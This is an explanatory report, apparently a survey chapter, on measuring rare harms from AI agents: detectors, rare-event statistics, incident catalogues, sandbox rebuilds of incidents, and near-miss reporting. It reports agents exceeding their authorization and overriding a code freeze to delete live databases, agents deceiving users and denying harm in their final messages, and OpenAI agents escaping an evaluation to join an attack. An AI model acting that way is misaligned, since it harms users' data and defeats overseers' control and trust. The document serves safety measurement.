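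Some actions can be judged only by someone who knows the conditions that preceded them. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows, and both workflows in a pair end in the same action. In one pair, the agent publishes a promotional product update, which is allowed only after a review. The review is complete in the harmless version and incomplete in the other.

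A language model given only the final action detected 9% of the violations. When it was also given the earlier steps and relevant records, and instructed to work out the state before deciding, it detected 96% and correctly cleared 94% of the harmless versions. The 9% is low largely because Cong and colleagues chose cases in which the action looked innocent. The result on the harmless versions is better evidence, since a judge that flagged every publication would have cleared none of them.

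One safeguard read the earlier steps without working out the state, and still let through 92% of the violations. GuardAgent, which reasons about the trajectory, let through 39%. The two safeguards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of working out the state.

"State" here means the conditions before the action, not a snapshot after the run. That snapshot would show the new product page the user requested, but a state check would detect the missing approval only if it also read the approval record.

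Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of runs by a retailer's marketing agent. They report that among risky runs, 8% of outcomes violated policy, but 61% of proposed final actions would have done so if carried out. For example, a draft campaign might contain confidential prices that the agent had not yet sent to anyone. They counted a flagged action only if replaying it in a sandbox produced a violation.

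### Matching the detector to the harm

| Harm or near miss | Suitable detector |
|---|---|
| Lasting, unauthorized change to data in the snapshot | Fixed comparison of snapshots |
| Change that is harmful because of its meaning, such as a decoy payment card | Language model that reads the state |
| Skipped check or blocked attempt | Fixed rule about tool calls, or a trajectory judge if the rule is hard to write |
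| Private information in a reply, or obedience to an attacker's instruction | Trajectory judge |
| Action that is allowed only under certain conditions | Fixed rule if the conditions are in known fields; otherwise a judge with the earlier steps and records |

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* similarly uses fixed checks when a tool call, its result or a change in the state is enough to determine whether a violation occurred, and a language-model judge when the request or the content needs interpretation. If the judge can't decide and no other violation appears, the study leaves the run out of its unsafe rate instead of counting it as safe.

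### Turning disagreements into new checks

Human review is most useful on runs where the detectors disagree. The two detectors disagreed on 24 of the 147 OS-Harm runs for which both gave verdicts. The trajectory judge alone flagged nine runs, of which eight were harmful, while the state reader alone flagged 15, of which six were harmful. If people reviewed all 24, the error rate on the remaining runs would be 15%, compared with 20% if every run flagged by either detector were treated as harmful. The reviewers would still miss the 14 harms that neither detector found.

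Setia and colleagues propose using disagreements to improve the fixed checks, which can then score later runs cheaply. A tester could do this in four steps:

1. Run the detectors on many variants of each task, including different ways of causing the same harm, and collect the runs on which they disagree.
2. Have a person establish what happened, using the snapshots and a log of every write.
3. Write a rule for the harm itself, such as one that looks for a stolen file's contents, not for the name or folder that the agent used in one run.
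4. Test the rule on harmless runs by real agents as well as on the runs that inspired it.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) reports on a rule about the required sequence of tool calls, written after the results were known. The rule caught all 50 runs with a planted wrong-tool error and flagged none of the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the task's own checker had passed.

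## How can a limited number of runs estimate the rate of rare harm?

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the number of chances to cause harm. When harm is rare, this rate is hard to estimate because testers often observe no harms and can count the chances in several ways.

### What to divide by

Suppose a tester asks two agents, A and B, to remove the test accounts, 1,000 times each. The settings file always names the live database, and both agents have permission to write to it. An agent encounters the hazard when it connects to the database. Agent B often gives up or asks a question before connecting.

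| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-changing calls | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| Runs that reach the database | 800 | 300 |
| Harmful runs | 40 | 30 |
| Harm per run | 4% | 3% |
| Harm per state-changing call | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harm per encounter with the hazard | 5% | 10% |

Agent B has a lower rate of harm per run than Agent A only because it seldom reaches the database. When it does, it is twice as likely as A to delete customer records. If an update stopped B from giving up, and it was no more careful in the extra runs, its rate of harm per run would rise to 10%. The rate per call exaggerates A's advantage because A saves notes as it works, and those harmless writes increase the denominator.

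Harm per encounter is the best of the three for comparing how careful two agents are. Harm per run is closer to what a customer would experience, but only if hazards are as common at the customer's firm as in the test. If the settings file is wrong in one job out of 50, and other jobs do no harm, A's 4% harm rate becomes 0.08% of jobs.

The ranking of real agents can also reverse when only runs in which the agent encountered the hazard are counted. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) records whether each planted hazard reached the agent. For the type it labels "authority", Qwen3 235B showed the failure in 34% of all runs and GLM-5 in 37%. Among runs in which the agent had read the planted material, the rates were 56% for Qwen3 and 52% for GLM-5. Across all the models, the failure also appeared in 7.1% of runs in which the agent never read the material, so the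 hazard does not explain every failure.

### Why runs from one template are not independent

Testers often write one template and vary the names, dates and wording to produce many tasks. If an agent falls into the template's trap in one version, it will probably do so in the others, so ten such runs provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Suppose a tester makes ten tasks from each of 30 templates, and an agent causes harm in every task from three templates and in no others. The harm rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. But tasks from the same template all had the same outcome, so the tester has effectively observed harm in 3 templates out of 30, which gives an interval of about 2% to 27%.

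Most cases lie somewhere between full agreement within a template and none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that adjusts for how strongly the results agree:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i caused harm and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the overall rate of harm. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same template. If runs from one template tend to have the same outcome, the products are mostly positive and the clustered error is larger than SE. Miller found that the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test.

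Researchers can also resample whole templates. For SABench, whose 201 tasks come from 47 templates, *Task Success Is Not Enough* draws 47 templates at random with replacement, recalculates the rate of unauthorized writes, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The gap of 16.4 percentage points between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 has an interval of 8.9 to 24.8 points, so the rates clearly differ, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues use the same method to resample the 76 source tasks behind their 328 cases. Neither interval accounts for variation between repeated runs of the same task.

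Whether a result appears statistically significant can depend on what counts as one observation. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exceed their authority less often when doing so would cause direct harm. They compared 91 pairs of scenarios, running each scenario with 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software. The violation rate was 17.9% with direct harm and 20.8% without. This difference looks like strong evidence if all 2,184 matched runs are treated as independent (p = 0.002). The researchers rightly treat each pair of scenarios as one observation instead, which gives only weak evidence (p = 0.12).

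### What zero observed harms means

If the true harm rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 runs without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful runs in a million.

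| Clean independent runs | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful runs in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Serious damage occurred in roughly one in 1,900 of the logged coding sessions described earlier. A tester would need about 5,700 runs without serious damage to show that a new agent's rate is lower than that.

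If the 300 clean runs come from only 30 templates, and runs from the same template always agree, the upper bound rises to about 3/30, or 10%. Miller's formula cannot correct for this, because when every run is clean, every score equals the average and the formula returns an error of zero. The data then contain no information about how strongly harms would cluster, so the tester has to make an assumption, and the cautious one is to count templates instead of runs.

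### The chance of at least one harm in repeated use

If each run has an independent probability p of causing harm, the probability of at least one harm in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each run independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of seeing at least one harmful run passes 50% at 69 runs and reaches 63% at 100. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the steps within a run.

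If each of k runs has probability p of causing harm, the expected number of harms is kp, which is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

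The assumption of independence often fails here too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results from the coding agent SWE-agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. One mistake therefore makes another more likely, so a per-step average is a poor guide to how a run will go after an error.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their authorization cases three times with each of the 24 agent setups. At least one of the three runs contained a violation in 24.3% of the 720 setup-case combinations. If violations occurred independently at the benchmark's overall rate of 19.2% per run, about 47% of the combinations would have had at least one.

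This clustering changes how harm is spread across users. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of runs because 1% of tasks always go wrong. If each of 100 users repeats a single task 100 times, on average one user suffers harm every time and the other 99 never do. If every run had an independent 1% chance of harm, about 63 of the 100 users would suffer at least one harm. The expected total is 100 harmful runs in both cases.

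### Forecasting harms that the test never produced

The 3/n bound uses only whether each run caused harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the behaviour in question. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will look safe if a tester tries it once, but it is closer to failure than a query that does so once in a billion. This gives language models something like the continuous closeness scale that time-to-collision provides for cars, and the method extrapolates it with a form of extreme value theory. It has four steps:

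1. Draw a test set of queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many outputs or by reading the model's own probability of writing one particular output.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
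4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed.

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

forecast probability = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

(The paper prints the first of these formulas with the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. A line drawn through these two points, instead of fitted to ten, has a slope of about −8.0 and an intercept of about −22.4.

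| Rarity of the query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (observed) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| One in 1,000 (observed) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by about 0.29. A developer planning for 100,000 queries can therefore expect the worst one to have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour, 20 times the highest chance in the test.

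The same line also forecasts the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour when each query runs once. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using as few as 100 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which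 fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown or seeking power. It did so under many system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that need a forecast, where no test prompt had raised that probability above one half. Choosing an option on a questionnaire is also much simpler than operating tools, as the paper partly acknowledges.

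All of these tests used evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real users may adapt to a model or use it in new ways, and they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when that happens.

Even if test jobs and real jobs come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of job. Suppose one job in 5,000 has a settings file that names the live database. A test of 1,000 jobs has an 82% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 real jobs would contain about 20. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary jobs, even if it fits them well.

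Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail badly on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. It was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one test set, which was chosen to illustrate a large error. They identify missing kinds of query as one cause and the shape of the tail as another, because the forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line.

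### Can the method work for agents?

Schwarzer and Niekum also extended the forecast to a gridworld agent that has to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The risk score for each layout is the reward the agent is expected to lose compared with the best possible route. About 0.15% of layouts have many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually contains none, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three.

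The proposed remedy is to train the agent until the forecast becomes accurate. Training repeatedly splits a large set of layouts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalizes the agent for the error in the forecast. This reduced the squared error on new layouts by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15, but the new method did better once both forecasts had a further statistical correction. The training needs examples of the rare trap layouts, so it doesn't help with hazards that nobody thought to include.

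For a language-model agent, the equivalent of a query is a task with a particular starting state, and the task's elicitation probability is the share of repeated runs that cause harm. If an agent causes harm in 0.01% of runs on a task, measuring that rate directly takes about 10,000 runs for each harmful one, on average. Running 1,000 tasks that many times takes 10 million runs. Calculating the model's probability of one particular output requires far less compute, but it misses other sequences of tool calls that can delete the same accounts.

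Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The tester builds a version of the model that misbehaves more often, samples from that version, and gives each harmful output a smaller weight:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here k is the number of outputs sampled, h(x) is 1 if output x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of producing x, and q(x) is the altered model's. If 100 of 1,000 outputs from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those 100, the original model's estimated rate of harm is 0.01%.

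With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. They also showed that a single attempt per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harm. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples each.

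They then used the estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, apparently with success. However, the test and deployment sets came from a random split of 7,725 paraphrases of only 309 requests. If they split individual paraphrases, as the description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both sets. The result would then provide little evidence about new kinds of request, because paraphrases of one request, like runs from one template, are not independent.

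Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, cite the deletion of a production database as a reason to estimate very rare events. Their method handled probabilities down to one in a billion, but only for text events in two small models, not for tool calls. They note that the ratio p(x)/q(x) multiplies across every word or word fragment the model writes, so small differences between p and q can make the weights unstable over a long output. An agent's trajectory may be much longer than the outputs in these tests. Angell and colleagues leave agents to future work, so the method has not yet been shown to forecast harm from an agent with real software tools.

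### Adding up small and large harms

So far each run has counted as harmful or harmless. To include severity, a tester can give each harm a weight and add up the weights. Suppose two more agents, C and D, each complete 1,000 runs, and a stray comment on a ticket has a weight of 1.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Stray comments | 100 | 20 |
| Deletions of the customer accounts | 0 | 1 |
| Total if a deletion counts as 50 | 100 | 70 |
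| Total if a deletion counts as 1,000 | 100 | 1,020 |

With the lower weight, the agent that deleted the customer accounts looks safer. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a similar problem in a risk score based on an agent's tools. The score gives a weight of 0.5 to tools that only read internal data and 5 to tools that make irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. If these weights were simply added, ten read-only tools would count as much as one irreversible tool, so a harmless search tool with dozens of functions could end up in the highest risk class. The paper therefore limits how much the number of tools can add to the score.

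Weighting each harm by its cost partly solves the problem, because the total then estimates the average loss. That average is useful to an insurer or a large company that can absorb an occasional disaster. It is less useful to a small firm that would not survive losing its customer accounts, even if the agent rarely causes minor harms such as leaving stray comments.

The total also doesn't show how uncertain the severe part is. One deletion in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. With a weight of 50, deletions could therefore add between about 1 and 280 points per 1,000 runs to agent D's total. Agent C had no deletions, but the 3/n bound still allows up to three per 1,000 runs, or 150 points. The stray comments are frequent enough for their rate to be estimated fairly precisely, but they matter least.

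Reporting different kinds of harm separately avoids some of this. In SABench, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 made unauthorized writes in almost the same share of runs, 18.4% and 18.9%. But MiniMax made unauthorized writes visible to outsiders in 8.5% of runs, compared with 12.4% for Kimi.

When severity has a natural scale, a tester can report the probability of exceeding each level, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does for prompts that make a model consume excessive computing resources. For the customer database, the tester would report separate probabilities that a run deletes at least one real account, at least 100 and at least 1,000. Each probability needs its own upper bound, because usually no test run will reach the highest level.

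## What do real incidents look like, and do sandbox tests reproduce them?

Most of the documented harm from agents in real use came from ordinary tasks that went wrong, without an attacker. Researchers have rebuilt 96 reported incidents in sandboxes, and current models repeat about half of them. Neither the reports nor the rebuilt cases show how often such harm happens, because nobody knows how many other runs involved the same hazards or ended well.

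### Three collections of failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent failures and weaknesses disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each event or campaign is one record, regardless of how many articles covered it or how many victims it had. The registry counts harm only if somebody suffered a real consequence. For example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but this does not count as harm because no customer suffered from it.

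| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Some of these records don't concern agents as defined here. The registry's counts imply that 44 of the 92 failures without an attacker involved physical machines that don't use generative AI. A generative AI system took the harmful action in only 38 of the 92. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and label the records.

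Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for failures in 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public bug reports filed by users, about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure and kept 789. People then read those and confirmed 547, so the count omits any real failures that the models discarded. The most common types were breaking a user's explicit constraint, performing destructive operations such as deleting code, and getting around access controls.

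In one of these cases, a developer asked Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a small development database on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent chose an enterprise-grade service costing $375 a month and duplicated several other resources. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the task's bounds. In higher tiers, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language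 model then ranks the cases within each tier.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

METR grades the agent's conduct, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas grade the damage and the work needed to repair it. An agent that deleted 1,200 customer accounts by mistake would rank high on their scale but would not appear in METR's list. Many of METR's cases are also not incidents in the sense used here. Eighteen come from its own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

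### Reports without a denominator

The 547 confirmed failures are 3.3% of the GitHub issues. This percentage doesn't measure how often coding sessions fail, because developers have no reason to file an issue when a session goes well.

People are also more likely to report serious damage. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical. In the logged coding sessions that Tang and colleagues examined, fewer than one in ten of the episodes that developers objected to led to any damage. The two severity scales differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues could calculate a rate because they started from a set of sessions, regardless of what happened in them.

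The mix of sources can also distort comparisons within a catalogue. In the registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous generative agents involve real harm, compared with 24% for semi-autonomous ones. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because it arises largely from researchers' disclosures, which rarely involve harm and make up a larger share of the semi-autonomous records. Among failures without an attacker, 13 of 16 records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 16 of 17 for semi-autonomous ones. One security researcher's website supplied so many of the records that removing it raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31% across all generative agents that acted.

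### Accidents in use, attacks in research

For ROGUE-AI, a project that rebuilds reported failures, Wang and colleagues first compiled their own catalogue of incidents. Language-model agents searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The agents checked each one against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

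Of the 199 incidents that met the project's criteria, 72 had done harm in real use and 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. (The rest came from companies' own evaluations and from reports of attack campaigns.)

| | Harm in real use | Demonstrated by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| Involved an attacker | 10 | 88 |
| Caused by prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

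A benchmark built from researchers' demonstrations would therefore test for almost none of what went wrong in actual use. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about InjecAgent, a widely cited set of 1,054 test cases that all contain an attacker's instruction.

The contrast probably overstates how rare attacks are, since public reports may miss quiet thefts, but it doesn't depend much on how the incidents were labelled. A language model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if the original labels were wrong in the other six cases, at least 56 of the 72 incidents would have had no attacker.

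Data loss was the most common harm, in 32 of the 72 incidents. The most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or file path (23 incidents), followed by taking high-impact actions that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit (21). The order of those two causes is uncertain, because the second labelling matched the first on cause in only 55 of the 72 incidents.

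### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

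They treat such a report as a claim about cause and effect, and test it in five steps:

1. A language model breaks the report down into a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm, and ties each to a sentence in the sources. For Replit, the action is running the software's tests and the harm is the loss of live data.
2. Another model builds the incident version. The agent gets a command line, a rule declaring the freeze, and a user's request to fix a broken search function. A README file says that the tests use the live database. Their setup code recreates one of its tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 records.
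3. The builder also makes a matched control, in which the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same.
4. Scripted agents try both versions. A reckless script must cause the harm in the incident version and never in the control, while a careful script must not cause it in either. A model from another company checks that ordinary work would lead an agent to the hazard, and that the builder has added no pressure or hints that the report lacks.
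5. The agents under test run both versions several times, and code inspects the final state to decide whether the harm occurred.

The hazard's effect is the difference between the two harm rates:

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

In a sandbox test, the tester decides whether the hazard is present, so a difference in harm between runs with and without it is evidence that the hazard caused the difference. Ordinary incident reports provide weaker evidence because other events that day could also have caused the harm.

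Across the five models tested, agents wiped the live records in about half of the Replit incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. This contrast supports the report's explanation, but the rate varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wiped nothing in 60 repeat runs. Two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, also lost no records in three runs each, because their agents asked for permission during the freeze.

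### Results across 108 replications

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of the 96 incidents, including attacks, and ran each model three times in every version. The control rates in the table cover all replications.

| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm in controls | Harm with the hazard: no attacker | Harm with the hazard: prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
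| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% |

Every model did more harm in the replications without an attacker than in those with prompt injection. This may not hold for other kinds of attack, since the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of runs when the attack came through a malicious tool the user had installed.

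Wang and colleagues say that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, counting extra attempts made after the main runs. In the main runs, 57 replications (53%) produced harm at least once. For the other 51, the team tried older or weaker models and adjusted replications that seemed to lack something. This reproduced 39 more, 23 of them with the older or weaker models and no adjustment. Those 23 include a cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000 that an agent made by confusing two units. The 53% figure is the better guide to whether current models still make the reported mistakes.

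A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications.

To find out why agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues reran the replications in which each model had caused harm most often, in 85% to 98% of runs. This time, they added a note after every tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests delete the live database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. With an irrelevant note of the same length, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. The agents therefore seem to have caused much of the harm because they didn't recognize the danger, although some models often continued even after the note described it.

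### A cause without a frequency

Every incident run contains the hazard because the tester put it there. The rate of harm in real use also depends on how often real jobs contain the hazard, as with the settings file in the customer-database example. No incident catalogue records how often they do.

Even for jobs that contain a hazard, the measured rates may be too high, because the replications start from hazards that an agent had already failed to avoid. If agents had noticed and avoided a shared database, the news would not have reported it. The pooled rates also depend on the incidents chosen. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. A different set of 108 replications could easily give averages well outside the range of 18% to 33%.

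### Where a replication departs from the incident

Reports rarely give the model's version, its standing instructions or the conversation before the harmful step, so the builder has to fill these gaps with neutral guesses, which can determine the result. As a check, a second model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same (11 of 30 runs for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old), but the results matched on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. A single replication is therefore weak evidence about a single incident.

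Twelve replications never produced the reported harm. Seven concern destructive commands or cloud systems, and their incident reports describe the command that caused the harm but little of what led up to it. Failing to reproduce an incident does not show that the report is false, because a replication with no harm in 15 runs could still have a true harm rate as high as 20%.

In seven replications, the control differs from the incident version in more than the hazard, so the other differences may explain part of the measured effect. In two others, a malicious mail server copies every message the agent sends, so the test measures the server's behavior more than the agent's judgment.

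An offline test may also reproduce only part of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation began exchanging messages on a board that nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues were able to reproduce the first step. Of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed, 11 posted requests for it when a configuration file listed a message board. None of 70 agents posted when the file listed a read-only service instead. The researchers could not reproduce the OpenAI agents' later escape because it relied on flaws in OpenAI's own systems.

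### Which measures would have registered these incidents?

None of the usual measures would have registered the incidents unless somebody had first put the hazard in the sandbox. Suppose a tester had done so. Applying the measures from earlier sections to five of the reported cases gives quite different results:

| Incident | A measure that would register it | A measure that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
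| Replit's agent ran tests that wiped the live database | Comparison of snapshots that include the live database | List of dangerous commands, since running tests is routine |
| Anthropic's Cowork copied placeholders for files stored online, then deleted the originals | Comparison that includes the online files | Rule that a check must come before a deletion, if the placeholder passes the check |
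| An email assistant lost the instruction only to suggest deletions, then deleted over 200 emails | Authorization set with no deletions in it | Any test too short for the agent to condense its memory and lose the instruction |
| An OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of an Australian health-statistics portal | Rule about which pages the agent may open, or a trajectory judge | Count of unauthorized writes, since the agent could do this by reading alone |
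| Claude Code set up an oversized cloud database | Check on the cost of new resources | Check for deleted or altered data |

The Cowork case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on rules about careful procedure. Codex and Claude Code both repeated it in all three of their incident runs, because the empty placeholders passed the check the user had asked for.

Counting missing checks has another weakness, because the count that Rabinovich and colleagues use depends only on whether the agent looked up a fact. An agent that ignored the answer could pass. A language model examined 164 harmful runs by two of the models and found that in 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard. In the other 100, the agent had read nothing that showed the hazard, so a trajectory judge that stopped at that point would have had no more evidence than the agent did.

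The agent's closing message is no substitute. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful runs.

The matched controls suggest a better way to look for near misses. If an agent runs the tests in the Replit control without finding out which database they use, it has behaved like the agent in the lucky run, and only the temporary database prevents the loss. Testers could count such runs in every control and compare the counts with the harm rates in the incident versions. This would show directly whether near misses rise and fall with harm in the same sandbox.

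### Collecting near misses from real use

Companies that deploy agents see near misses that never reach the public record. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for collecting them, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a confidential system for learning from security incidents and near misses without assigning blame.

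According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members of a proposed exchange would report cases in which an AI system enters another organization's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorization. They would also report "certain near misses". The exchange would receive a confidential first report within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

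Members would have to keep the prompts, tool calls and permissions involved, details that Wang and colleagues often had to guess. But the triggers Axios lists mostly concern intrusions and leaks. They might not cover an agent deleting its own user's data, which is the most common kind of harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue.

The model for SAFE is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported hazards and near misses since the 1970s. The space agency NASA runs it, so reports don't go to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before it shares anything. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) adds two legal protections:

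- The FAA will not use a report to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident.
- If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it still waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who reported it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no others in the past five years.

Axios reports that SAFE has no such protection for companies that disclose damaging details. This is a serious weakness. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary system fails if the people who should report expect a fine. An alliance of companies can promise confidentiality, but it cannot bind regulators or courts. Its members are counting on cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat information, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But agreeing with a draft is much easier than handing over the record of one's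 own agent breaking into a customer's systems. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were involved in several of the best-known incidents, do not belong to the alliance.

Mandatory reporting also has gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that California officials did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to meet the state's reporting threshold.

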